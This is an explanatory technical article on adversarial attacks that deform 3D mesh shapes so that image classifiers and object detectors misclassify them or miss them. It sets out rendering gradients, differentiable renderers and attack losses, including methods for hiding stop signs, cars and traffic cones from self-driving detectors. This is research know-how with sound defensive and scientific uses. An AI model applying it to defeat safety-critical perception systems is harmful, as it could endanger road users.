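# Adversarial displacement of mesh vertices against image classifiers and object detectors

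## Meshes, rendering and the idea of attacking shape

Adversarial displacement of mesh vertices is a way to make image recognition models fail by changing the shape of a three-dimensional object. The attacker starts with a digital model of an object such as an aeroplane, slightly moves the points that define its surface, leaves its colours unchanged, and turns the result into an image. If the attack works, a person still recognises an aeroplane, but the model outputs "bicycle" or nothing. Researchers first published attacks of this kind in 2018. They grew out of a larger body of work on altered pixels, which also supplied most of their vocabulary.

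### From a mesh to an image

A mesh represents a surface as points in space, called vertices, joined by edges into flat triangles, called faces. *MeshAdv* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2018), the best-known attack on shape, writes a mesh as $S = (V, F, T)$. $V$ lists the vertices, each with three coordinates. $F$ lists the faces, each as three whole numbers that identify its corners in $V$. A cube needs 8 vertices and 12 faces, since each square side splits into two triangles. $T$ is the texture, the colours on the surface. Graphics software usually wraps a flat picture around the object to colour it, but *MeshAdv* simplifies the texture to one colour per face.

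To get an image, one also needs a camera and some light. The mesh sits at the origin, and four numbers describe the camera, $P = (d, \theta, \phi, \psi)$: its distance, its angle around the object, its elevation and its tilt. The lighting $L$ consists of one or more distant lamps, each with a direction and a colour, plus an ambient light that reaches every face equally. A renderer $R$ is the program that combines all this into an image:

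$$I = R(S; P, L)$$

The renderer first computes the face normal of each triangle, the unit vector perpendicular to it. The normal determines how brightly a given light illuminates the face. For face $i$ with normal $n_i$, ambient light $a$, and $k$ lamps with directions $l^d_j$ and colours $l^c_j$, the brightness is

$$s_i = a + \sum_{j=1}^{k} l^c_j \, \max(l^d_j \cdot n_i,\, 0)$$

The dot product is the cosine of the angle between the normal and the direction of the lamp, and taking the maximum with zero ensures that a lamp behind the face adds no brightness. The renderer multiplies this brightness by the face's colour and projects the faces onto the image plane, keeping the face nearest to the camera at each pixel.

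Changing a mesh's shape can change its shading even when its colours stay the same. With an ambient light of 0.2 and one lamp of 0.8, a face that points straight at the lamp has brightness 1.0. At an angle of 60 degrees it has 0.6, and at 50 degrees about 0.71, so tilting it from 60 to 50 degrees makes it nearly a fifth brighter. Neighbouring faces share vertices, so moving one vertex tilts several faces at once and can also shift the object's outline.

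This model of light is crude. It treats surfaces as perfectly matt and ignores shadows and light bouncing between surfaces. Xiao and colleagues accept these simplifications because they want a differentiable renderer, a program that can also compute how the pixels change when the scene changes. Shapes made in such a renderer therefore don't account for the effects of shadows.

### What the attacked models output

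An image classifier takes an image and outputs a probability for every label on a fixed list. Its answer is the label with the highest probability. It gives one answer per image, even if the image shows a whole street.

An object detector both locates and labels the objects in a scene. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes how YOLO v2 ("You Only Look Once"), a leading detector of the time, does this. The network divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, for a total of 1,805. Each box has a position, a size, a confidence that it contains any object, and a probability for each of 80 classes. The software multiplies the confidence by the probability of the most likely class and discards the box if the product falls below a threshold. It then removes boxes that largely overlap with a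 higher-scoring one.

Detectors are harder to attack because an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign has to keep the stop-sign score below the threshold in every candidate box. As the sign moves through the frame, different grid cells predict those boxes.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term adversarial example for an input that someone has altered slightly, and on purpose, so that a network gives a wrong answer. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the network $f$ output that label:

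$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x + r) = l$$

with all pixel values staying in their normal range. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. Random noise has nothing like the same effect. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left the network right about half the time, while deliberate changes more than ten times fainter brought its accuracy to zero.

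Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. Theoretical work continues, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), but an attacker can exploit the effect without knowing its cause.

A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack is easier because any wrong label counts. Eykholt and colleagues added a goal that applies only to detectors, the disappearance attack, in which the detector fails to report an object that is present. The success rate is the share of test images in which the attack achieves its goal, so a 90% rate means something different for each goal. Careful experimenters start from images that the network gets right, so that they don't count errors it was already making.

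Attacks also depend on what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the network's structure and parameters. Such an attacker can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each input affects the output. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the predictions. Without access to the target's gradients, this attacker can use those of a surrogate network to make the attack and then try it on the target.

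That works only if the attack transfers, meaning it succeeds on a network, renderer or camera that the attacker did not use to make it. Szegedy and colleagues already found that adversarial examples often carry over to networks with a different structure or different training images, but the rate varied widely. In their experiments with digits, a second network misclassified between 2% and 87% of the images made for the first, depending on the pair.

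### From pixels to printed objects

To change pixels directly, an attacker must control the camera's output. An attacker with that kind of access to a car has simpler ways to cause harm, so researchers soon asked whether they could put the alterations on physical objects instead. In 2016 Alexey Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images on paper, photographed them nearly head-on, and found that many still fooled a classifier. The same year Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames that misled a face recognition system. Other groups then showed that ordinary adversarial images tend to lose their effect after small changes in angle or distance.

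Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by building the changes into the search. Their method, expectation over transformation, optimises the average result over many random views instead of the result for a single image:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

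Here $x$ is the original, $x'$ the altered version, and $t$ a random transformation such as a rotation or a change of distance or lighting. The first term rewards a high probability for the target label. The second penalises visible difference, measured by $d$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The program cannot average over infinitely many views, so at each step it draws a batch (40 in the 3D experiments) and follows the average gradient.

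The attacker chooses the distribution $T$, and the method gives no guarantee for views outside it. The attacker can't simply make $T$ very broad, because a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger, more visible alteration, as Athalye and colleagues observe.

They applied the method to the texture of 3D objects and left the shapes unchanged. They then had two objects printed in colour, a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso. A standard classifier labelled unaltered prints correctly every time. They photographed each altered print 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, as another wrong class in 16, and as a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball as an espresso in 59 and as a baseball in 10. Two printed objects are a small sample, but the simulations covered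 200 combinations of object and target label, with an average success rate of 83%.

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) used a variant of the same averaging to design a garish sticker that fools a classifier when placed next to almost any object. They made no attempt to hide it. A classifier labelled a photograph of a table with a banana as "banana" with 97% confidence, but changed the label to "toaster", with 99% confidence, when the sticker was on the table.

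Physical attacks fooled classifiers before they fooled detectors. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that stop signs built to fool a classifier did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN, another common detector. The makers of those signs had cropped each image to the sign before classifying it, whereas a detector has to locate the sign at whatever size and angle it appears. Nine months later, Eykholt and colleagues added random sizes, positions and perspectives to the optimisation and printed a stop-sign poster that YOLO v2 missed in 85.6% of video frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. Faster R-CNN, which they had not used in making the poster, missed it in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors. On these numbers, good transfer between networks under one set of conditions is a poor guide to transfer under another.

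### From colour to shape

All of these attacks add colour to something. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, instead placed a differentiable renderer in front of a classifier and used gradient descent to change a scene's lighting, material or surface normals, while limiting how much any pixel's value could change. The attacks were untargeted. Changing the normals alone succeeded in 89.27% of cases against the classifier AlexNet and 88.41% against another, ResNet-34. Changing the lighting alone succeeded in 29.61% and 14.16%, and changing pixels directly succeeded in 100% and 99.57%.

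Zeng and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the gap. They stored the normals as a grid with one direction per pixel, so an attacker could brighten or darken one spot almost independently of the rest, which is close to attacking the pixels directly. Changing the lighting, by contrast, affects many pixels at once.

The same freedom makes it doubtful that these are attacks on shape at all. The camera and vertices never move, and nothing forces neighbouring normals to fit together into one surface, so there may be no object with the normals the attack produces. Xiao and colleagues also note that the approach may produce implausible shapes.

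Moving vertices avoids the difficulty because the normals then follow from the vertex positions. The result is always a surface that can be rendered from another side, though it may have spikes or parts that pass through each other, so these attacks need some restraint on deformation. Two groups posted attacks of this type within about two months of each other. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) came first, in August, with *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*. They note that pixels in a photograph measure light that has interacted with the geometry of a scene, so altering pixels one by one doesn't correspond to anything that happens in front of a camera. They proposed altering the lighting and the geometry instead.

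MeshAdv, which followed in October, gave a reason for attacking shape that has more to do with concealment. Many objects have a distinctive shape and a plain surface. A pattern painted on a uniformly grey aeroplane, for example, may reveal the attack to a person or to a defence that looks for such patterns. Xiao and colleagues therefore chose uniformly coloured models, such as aeroplanes and bicycles, which people recognise by shape alone, and changed the shape. The argument is fair for plain objects but weaker for a delivery van covered in lettering, where one more pattern would hardly stand out. It also assumes that the deformation is less noticeable than paint would be, which needs to be tested by experiment.

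Attacks on texture have remained more common than attacks on shape. The survey *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) reviews 28 works connected with differentiable rendering, 24 of them attacks. It lists 15 works that manipulate texture, 7 that manipulate geometry, 5 the object's pose, 2 lighting and 1 the sensor, with some works counted under more than one heading. The geometry category includes simulated rain and snow and an attack on LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, so the figure of 7 overstates how many works attack image models through mesh shape. Hull and colleagues attribute texture's lead to history, because the first adversarial attacks altered flat images and texture was the part of a 3D object most like a flat image.

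Experiments on shape attacks differ mainly in how much the attacker controls. The attacker controls the most when the altered mesh is tested with the same renderer, camera position, lighting and network used to make it, and MeshAdv succeeds almost every time under these conditions. Some experiments test the mesh from new camera angles, so the attacker no longer controls the viewpoint. Others use a different renderer, which calculates light and shadow differently, or a different network, whose gradients the attacker doesn't have. When researchers insert the altered object into recordings from real cars, the attacker no longer controls the surrounding scene. When they 3D-print the object and place it in front of a real camera, the attacker controls little more than the file sent to the printer.

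## How a network's error is turned into a movement of vertices

An attacker who knows a network's parameters can calculate how its output would change if any one pixel became slightly brighter or darker. To attack by changing an object's shape, the attacker has to extend this calculation from the pixels to the mesh faces they show, and from those faces to their vertices. The calculation then gives the direction in which a small movement of each vertex would most mislead the network.

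The calculation starts from a loss $C$, a number that gets smaller as the network's output gets closer to the wrong answer the attacker wants. The attacker renders the mesh, runs the network on the image, and moves each vertex $v$ a small step against the gradient of the loss, $\partial C/\partial v$. Liu and colleagues get this gradient from the chain rule, by way of the face normals. Written out for a single vertex, it is

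$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial v} = \sum_{i} \sum_{p \in i} \frac{\partial C}{\partial I_p}\,\frac{\partial I_p}{\partial n_i}\,\frac{\partial n_i}{\partial v}$$

where $i$ runs over the faces that meet at $v$, $n_i$ is the normal of face $i$, and $I_p$ is the value of a pixel $p$ that shows this face. The factor $\partial C/\partial I_p$ comes from backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients by working backwards through a network's layers. In training, engineers use those gradients to adjust the network's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and carries on to the pixels. The other two factors describe how the pixels depend on the normals and how the normals depend on the vertices. After each step the attacker renders the new shape and repeats the process. Liu and colleagues usually needed fewer than ten rounds, which took a few seconds.

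### From a pixel to the corner of a triangle

In MeshAdv's shading model, the colour of face $i$ is its own colour $t_i$ multiplied by the brightness $s_i$ given earlier, in which lamp $j$ has colour $l^c_j$ and direction $l^d_j$. For one colour channel, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial I_p}{\partial n_i} = t_i \sum_{j:\; l^d_j \cdot n_i > 0} l^c_j\, l^d_j$$

The ambient light has dropped out because it doesn't depend on the normal, and so have any lamps behind the face. A face that no lamp reaches therefore has a gradient of zero. A face whose colour values would exceed 1 also has a gradient of zero, because Xiao and colleagues cap them at 1. The model has no shadows or reflected light, so tilting a face changes only that face's shading. On a real object, it could also shift a shadow or reflect light onto a neighbouring part.

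Liu and colleagues make the same assumptions about surfaces and shadows, but replace the few separate lamps with a smooth pattern of light arriving from all directions. They build this pattern from 49 spherical harmonics per colour channel, basis functions that are the equivalent of a Fourier series on a sphere. Brightness still depends only on the normal, so the same chain rule applies.

What remains is the derivative of the normal. A program gets the normal of a triangle with corners $v_1, v_2, v_3$ from the cross product of two edges:

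$$n = \frac{(v_1 - v_2) \times (v_2 - v_3)}{\|(v_1 - v_2) \times (v_2 - v_3)\|}$$

One can differentiate this directly, but a geometric argument is quicker. Hold two corners still and move the third. If it slides within the plane of the triangle, the triangle changes shape but still faces the same way. Only movement along the normal matters, and it swings the triangle around the opposite edge like a trapdoor on its hinge. Let $h$ be the shortest vector from that edge to the moving corner, so that its length is the height of the triangle. Raising the corner by a small amount $\varepsilon$ swings the triangle through an angle of about $\varepsilon/\|h\|$ radians, and the normal tips back towards the hinge:

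$$n' \approx n - \varepsilon\,\frac{h}{\|h\|^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial n}{\partial v} = -\,\frac{h\, n^{\mathsf T}}{\|h\|^2}$$

We can check this with the vector $h + \varepsilon n$, which lies in the raised triangle. Its dot product with $n'$ is $\varepsilon - \varepsilon = 0$, ignoring terms in $\varepsilon^2$, so the two are perpendicular, as they should be.

Raising a corner thus tilts the normal away from that corner. Liu and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, although they too define $h$ as running from the edge to the corner. The mistake is probably only in the text, because if their program had the wrong sign, each step would have made the classifier more confident of the correct label and the attacks would have failed.

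Putting the factors together for a single lamp gives the gradient at vertex $v$:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial v} = -\sum_{i} \left[\, t_i\, l^c\, \frac{l^d \cdot h_i}{\|h_i\|^2} \sum_{p \in i} \frac{\partial C}{\partial I_p} \right] n_i$$

The outer sum runs over the lit faces that meet at $v$, and the inner sum runs over the pixels that show face $i$. The vector $h_i$ is the height vector of face $i$ at that corner. If brightening a face would lower the loss, and the lamp is on the same side as the corner, then $\partial C/\partial I_p$ is negative, $l^d \cdot h_i$ is positive, and the gradient points outwards along the normal. The attacker steps against the gradient and pushes the corner inwards, which tilts the normal towards the lamp and brightens the face.

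Each face contributes a movement only along its own normal. On a flat part of the object, where the normals all point the same way, the shading gradient can therefore push a vertex in or out but not sideways. The formula also sums the pixel gradients over each face. If brightening the left half of a face and darkening the right half would help fool the network, the two contributions cancel, because a flat face has a single brightness under this model. An attacker who can change pixels directly can make both changes.

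### Why the size of the triangles matters

The triangle's height is in the denominator, so the same movement has a larger effect on a smaller triangle. The following calculation is illustrative, and its numbers don't come from either paper.

Both groups scale their objects to fit between −1 and 1 along each axis, so an object is at most 2 units long. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues let no vertex move more than 0.002 units along any axis. On an aeroplane 40 metres long, that limit would be 4 centimetres.

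If one corner of a triangle with a height of 0.03 moves by 0.002 along the normal, the normal tilts by $\arctan(0.002/0.03)$, or about 3.8 degrees. A white face lit by a single full-strength lamp 45 degrees from its normal has a brightness of 0.71, the cosine of 45 degrees, which is level 180 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Tilting the normal by 3.8 degrees directly towards or away from the lamp changes the brightness by about 12 levels. This is the upper end for this movement, because a sideways tilt changes the brightness very little. If the opposite edge also moves by 0.002 the other way, the tilt and the change in brightness both roughly double.

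With a height of 0.3, the same movement tilts the normal by only 0.4 degrees and changes the brightness by about 1 level. This is one-tenth of the earlier effect, although the limit on how far the vertex may move is the same.

The effect of a tilt also depends on the angle of the light. If the lamp shines straight at the small triangle, a tilt of 3.8 degrees changes its brightness by only half a level, because the cosine is nearly flat around zero. An attacker can change the brightness much more with the same tilt on faces that the light hits at a slant.

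This explains a preparatory step in both 2018 papers. Liu and colleagues subdivide their meshes to more than 10,000 vertices before they attack. Xiao and colleagues use MeshLab, a mesh-processing program, to resample theirs into more, evenly spread triangles. Designers have little reason to divide a flat wing or tabletop into many triangles, and tiny vertex movements could hardly change the shading of the large triangles that result. A sphere of radius 1 with 10,000 evenly spread vertices has triangles about 0.033 high, close to the small triangle in the example. With triangles 0.3 high, it would have only about 120 vertices.

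Liu and colleagues say that finer meshes are easier to attack because more vertices give more degrees of freedom. This is true, and it eases the cancellation problem, since the halves of a divided face can brighten and darken separately. But it is only part of the explanation, because smaller triangles make it easier to change the brightness of even a single face. They also make it easier to roughen a surface by moving neighbouring vertices in opposite directions, which is one reason the attacks need penalties on deformation.

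### Where pixel values jump

The explanation so far assumes that each pixel keeps showing the same face. But moving a vertex also moves its edges, some of which separate the object from the background or from a more distant part of itself. When such an edge moves, pixels along it switch from one surface to the other.

In a simple renderer, each pixel takes the colour of whatever lies at its centre. As a triangle's edge moves towards that point, the pixel's colour stays the same, then jumps when the edge crosses the centre. The derivative of the colour with respect to the edge's position is zero on both sides of the jump and undefined at the jump. *GenDR* (2022) points out that conventional renderers are therefore already differentiable almost everywhere, but zero gradients don't indicate which way to move the vertices.

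A pixel in a real camera collects light over a small area, so its value changes gradually as an edge crosses it. Li, Aittala and colleagues (2018), in *Differentiable Monte Carlo Ray Tracing through Edge Sampling*, built a renderer around this fact. They treat a pixel as an average over an area and split its derivative into two parts. In simplified notation,

$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial v} = \underbrace{\iint \frac{\partial f}{\partial v}\, dx\, dy}_{\text{shading}} \;+\; \underbrace{\int_{\text{edges}} (f_{\text{in}} - f_{\text{out}})\, u \; d\ell}_{\text{boundary term}}$$

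Here $v$ is one coordinate of a vertex, $f$ is the colour at each point inside the pixel, $f_{\text{in}}$ and $f_{\text{out}}$ are the colours on the two sides of an edge, and $u$ is how fast the edge moves outwards as $v$ changes. The boundary term is large where a bright object stands against a dark background and zero where the colours on the two sides match. If the shading varies smoothly across the surface, only the edges that form an outline contribute. MeshAdv gives every face a single brightness, so the edges between faces contribute too, though the colour differences there are usually small.

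Another rough calculation gives an idea of how much an attacker loses without the boundary term. If an object 2 units wide fills 200 pixels, a movement of 0.002 is a fifth of a pixel. With an object of brightness 1.0 in front of a background of 0.2, a pixel on the outline can change by $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, or about 41 levels. That is more than three times the 12 levels from tilting a small triangle. But a round object of that width covers about 31,000 pixels, and only about 630 of them lie along its outline. Shading affects many more pixels than the outline does, but changes each one less, so there's no general reason to expect either effect to be negligible.

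### How renderers deal with outlines

Renderers can get the gradient or the image wrong at outlines. A wrong gradient moves vertices in a poor direction, so the attack may take longer, need a larger deformation or fail. A failed attack still can't appear to succeed, because the attacker checks the result by running the network on the finished image. If that image is wrong, however, the shape may fool the network only because of a flaw in the rendering, and the attack then fails when anyone renders the shape properly.

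#### Leaving visibility out

Liu and colleagues ignore the boundary term. Three of them, Liu, Tao and Jacobson, explain the reasoning most clearly in the slides for an earlier project, *Paparazzi* (2018), which edits 3D surfaces by processing pictures of them. They split rendering into visibility (which face each pixel shows) and orientation (how brightly that face appears). They reason that an infinitely small movement leaves visibility unchanged, so only orientation needs a derivative. Visibility does change over many steps, so the program recomputes it as the shape moves.

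When a renderer samples each pixel only at its centre, a small enough movement of an edge doesn't change which surface the pixel shows. The images are still correct by the renderer's standards, but the search gets no information about outlines, so any change in the outline that helps the attack is luck. Averaging over each pixel's area does provide this information, because even the smallest movement of an edge changes how much of the pixel the surface covers.

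*Constant-Memory Differentiable Light Tracing* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which a program has to locate a bar outside the picture using only an image of the hard-edged shadow it casts on a pattern of light. With the boundary term, the program corrected a shift of 0.128 units to within 0.0001 in about 40 steps. Without the term, the gradient was zero and the bar never moved. This problem affects attacks on shape much less, since they can still use shading. Leaving out visibility also keeps the derivatives simple, and the renderer of Liu and colleagues could handle more than 100,000 variables. They list derivatives of visibility as future work.

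#### Replacing the jump with a slope

Xiao and colleagues use the Neural Mesh Renderer, which Kato, Ushiku and Harada (2017) introduced in *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer*. It draws the image in the ordinary way, with sudden jumps in pixel brightness, but computes the gradient as if each jump were a gradual slope. Suppose a pixel shows a background of brightness 0.2, and a vertex would have to move 4 pixels to the right before a face of brightness 1.0 reached the pixel's centre. In the drawn image, the pixel would stay at 0.2 until the vertex had moved all 4 pixels, then jump to 1.0. For the gradient, the renderer spreads this change of 0.8 evenly over the 4 pixels, which gives $0.8/4 = 0.2$ per pixel of movement.

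Two further rules apply. If another surface would hide the edge at the point where it reaches the pixel, the gradient is zero. And for a pixel outside the face, the gradient passes only if the movement would change the pixel in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\frac{\partial I_p}{\partial x} = \begin{cases} \delta I / \delta x & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial C}{\partial I_p}\, \delta I < 0 \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

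where $\delta x$ is the distance the vertex must travel and $\delta I$ is the resulting jump. For a pixel inside the face, the renderer applies the same rule to movement in each direction and adds the results. One side effect is that pixels which the movement would make worse don't count against it.

In *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering*, Laine, Hellsten and colleagues (2020) object that such gradients don't match the rendered image. They were presenting a competing renderer, but the objection follows directly from the method. It seems particularly relevant to attacks with tiny displacements. A vertex that moves only a fifth of a pixel in total will never reach a pixel centre 4 pixels away, yet that pixel still affects the vertex's direction. The shading part of MeshAdv's gradient doesn't have this problem, because the lighting formula needs no artificial slope.

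#### Blurring the edges

Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Soft Rasterizer* (a different Liu), take the opposite approach and change the image so that it has no jumps. Every triangle $j$ has some influence on every pixel $i$, given by

$$D^i_j = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\pm\frac{d(i,j)^2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance from the pixel to the nearest edge of the triangle, the sign is positive inside the triangle and negative outside, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The influence is exactly 0.5 on the edge. With the default $\sigma = 0.0001$, it is 0.73 at a distance of 0.01 inside the edge and 0.27 at the same distance outside. The renderer then mixes the colours of all triangles with the weights

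$$w^i_j = \frac{D^i_j\, e^{z^i_j/\gamma}}{\sum_k D^i_k\, e^{z^i_k/\gamma} + e^{\epsilon/\gamma}}$$

where $z$ is larger for closer triangles, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that lets the background contribute, and $\gamma$ here controls how strongly the closest triangle dominates. As $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ approach zero, the result approaches an ordinary image.

The gradient is now the true gradient of the image, and it reaches even triangles hidden behind others. This helps when fitting a 3D model to a photograph, where a hidden part may need to come into view. For an attack, the method also has a drawback, because solid objects become slightly transparent near their edges. A network might respond to this haze, and the attacker would then be optimising a shape for a picture that no camera could take. Smaller values of $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ reduce the haze but bring back the sharp jumps, so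 the user has to compromise.

#### Smoothing only the outline

Laine and colleagues' renderer, nvdiffrast, draws a sharp image and then smooths the outlines with antialiasing, a standard computer graphics technique. It finds neighbouring pixels that show different triangles and checks whether an outline edge passes between their centres. If so, it blends one pixel's colour into the other, by an amount that rises from zero when the edge lies midway between the centres to 50% when it reaches a centre. The blend depends smoothly on the positions of the two vertices at the ends of the edge, which provides the missing gradient, although surfaces hidden from the camera receive none.

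The estimate of how much of a pixel the edge covers is exact only for long horizontal and vertical edges. For a long diagonal edge it can be off by an eighth of a pixel. Very fine meshes cause a different error, because the program detects only triangles that cover the centre of some pixel. If the triangles along the outline are too small to do so, the program can miss the outline there and return no gradient. Subdividing a mesh to gain control over its shading can therefore reduce control over its outline if the triangles become small compared with the pixels.

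Laine and colleagues randomly displaced the corners of a cube and could still recover its shape and colours from images of 4 by 4 pixels, in which the average triangle covered about half a pixel. The method failed at 2 by 2 pixels. Even at 4 by 4, about a quarter of the runs ended with a mesh that had folded through itself beyond repair, and they left those runs out of their averages. They did not penalise deformation in this test, so it also suggests what image gradients alone can do to a mesh.

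*Transforming a Non-Differentiable Rasterizer into a Differentiable One with Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (2024) calls nvdiffrast the state of the art, but proposes a method that works with an ordinary, non-differentiable renderer. The method shifts the inputs at random, renders again and estimates the gradient from the difference, though the estimate is noisy.

#### Estimating the boundary term

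Physically based renderers simulate the paths of light through a scene, including shadows and reflections. Many compute the boundary term itself. Li and colleagues pick an outline edge at random, favouring longer edges, then choose a random point on it and compare the colours just to either side. If another surface hides the point, the colours are equal and the sample adds nothing. Averaging many samples gives the correct gradient, with random noise that shrinks as samples are added. The same method works at the edge of a shadow. Li and colleagues name adversarial examples as one application.

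Their program was slow, taking between a second and a minute, roughly 10 to 20 times as long as rendering the image alone. It also assumes that no surfaces pass through each other, which may not hold when an attacker moves thousands of vertices.

*A Survey on Physics-based Differentiable Rendering* (Zeng, Cai and Zhao, 2025) describes a second family of methods, which avoid looking for edges. These methods change the variables of the calculation so that the edges stay still, which makes the boundary term part of the ordinary average. The earliest version estimated an edge's motion from a few extra light rays, which introduced a systematic error that more samples would not remove, but later versions corrected it.

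Applying automatic differentiation directly to a physically based renderer gives an incorrect gradient, because the program never samples the boundary. *Many-Worlds Inverse Rendering* (2024) makes this point and adds that efficiency and robustness remain difficult even with the right theory. *Integrating Learned Priors through Prior-Space Reparameterization for Physically Based Inverse Rendering* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. It uses Mitsuba 3, a widely used research renderer, and draws separate samples for edges that the camera sees directly and for those that matter only through shadows and reflections. It also clips the largest vertex gradients before every step and makes three changes to the standard gradient calculation, one of which removes false differences at creases in the surface. An attacker can now get gradients that include shadows, but must check them for noise and for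 errors like those at creases.

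## The loss function and the terms that limit deformation

An attacker who only follows the image gradient can end up with a mesh that has folded through itself, as in the cube test by Laine and colleagues. Most attackers therefore minimise a loss with two parts:

$$C(V') = L_{\text{adv}}(V') + \lambda\, L_{\text{shape}}(V')$$

$V'$ holds the altered vertex positions. The adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ is small when the network gives the wrong answer the attacker wants, and the penalty $L_{\text{shape}}$ is small when the deformation is mild by some measure. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. A vertex stops moving when a further step would raise the penalty more than it lowers the adversarial loss.

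### The adversarial loss

For a targeted attack on a classifier, the usual choice is cross-entropy. If $p_t$ is the probability that the network assigns to the target label $t$ for the rendered image, then

$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\log p_t$$

The loss is 4.6 when the target's probability is 1%, 0.69 at 50% and 0.01 at 99%. In an untargeted attack, the attacker instead minimises $\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. This makes the correct label less likely without favouring any particular replacement.

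Xiao and colleagues use cross-entropy in MeshAdv, but their printed equation lacks the minus sign. Taken literally, it would drive the target's probability towards zero. Their attacks succeed, so their code presumably has the right sign.

A classifier computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the target label's logit is $-(1 - p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the target's probability. Its magnitude is 0.99 when $p_t$ is 1% and 0.01 when $p_t$ is 99%. Once the network assigns the incorrect target label a probability near 1, the adversarial loss hardly affects the vertices, and the penalty pulls them back towards a smoother shape.

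Some attacks compare logits directly. Mariani, Cosmo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Surfaces via Band-Limited Perturbations*, use

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \max\Big(0,\; \max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t\Big)$$

where $Z_i$ is the logit of label $i$. This loss is zero as soon as the target has the highest logit, so the attacker deforms the shape no more than necessary. But a label that only just wins may lose again after a small change in the input. *Topo-ADV* (2026), an attack on point clouds (sets of 3D points without faces), adds a margin that the attacker can raise to get a more confident error.

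For the detector YOLOv3, Xiao and colleagues take the disappearance loss from Eykholt and colleagues:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \max_{z,\, b} H(z, b, y)$$

$H(z, b, y)$ is the probability that box $b$ in grid cell $z$ contains an object of class $y$, the class the attacker wants to hide. The loss uses the maximum of $H$ over all boxes in the image, so only the highest-scoring box contributes to its gradient. When that box's score falls below another's, the other box determines the gradient, and this repeats until all the scores are under the detector's threshold (25% by default in YOLO v2). An attacker who wants to hide only one of two chairs has to exclude the boxes around the other from the maximum.

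In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) design an object that, when placed on a car's roof, hides the car from a LiDAR detector. Their loss lowers the confidence of many boxes at once. It sums over all boxes that overlap the car and have a confidence above 0.1, with more weight on boxes that overlap more.

### Choosing the weight

If $\lambda$ is too small, the attack succeeds but badly distorts the shape, and if it is too large, the attack fails. Xiao and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by binary search, with five rounds of 1,000 optimisation steps each. In the usual form of this search, the attacker raises $\lambda$ after a success, lowers it after a failure, and keeps the successful shape with the smallest penalty. Five rounds can narrow the range of possible values by a factor of 32. They require 5,000 renderings for one object,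 one view and one target label, whereas Liu and colleagues usually needed fewer than ten steps.

The search weakens the penalty for objects that are hard to attack, so a success rate near 100% means little without a measure of how far the shapes had to change.

Other attackers fix the weight in advance. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes an attack on self-driving systems that combine cameras and LiDAR, in which an altered traffic cone must go undetected by both. Its penalty has a default weight of 20. In 20 driving scenes, the attack succeeded every time with a weight of 2 or 20, but only 65% of the time with a weight of 200.

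Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, also use a fixed weight. Their attack, TT3D, mainly changes texture and moves vertices as a supplement. They tried overall weights of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and chose 1,000. Higher weights kept the object closer to the original but lowered the success rate.

### Penalties on differences between neighbours

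MeshAdv has a single shape term, the Laplacian displacement loss. If $\Delta v_i$ is the displacement of vertex $i$ and $N(i)$ is the set of vertices joined to it by an edge, then

$$L_{\text{shape}} = \sum_i \sum_{q \in N(i)} \|\Delta v_i - \Delta v_q\|^2$$

The loss is zero if all vertices move by the same vector, and it grows when neighbours move differently.

On a regular triangular grid, where every vertex has six neighbours, the penalty per vertex falls as larger patches move together. If one vertex moves a distance $d$ and the rest stay put, six edges join vertices whose displacements differ by $d$. The double sum counts each edge twice, so the penalty is $12d^2$. If the six neighbours make the same movement, displacements differ only along the 18 edges that lead out of the group. The penalty is then $36d^2$ for seven vertices, or about $5.1d^2$ each. For a hexagonal patch of 331 vertices,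 it is $252d^2$, or less than $0.8d^2$ each.

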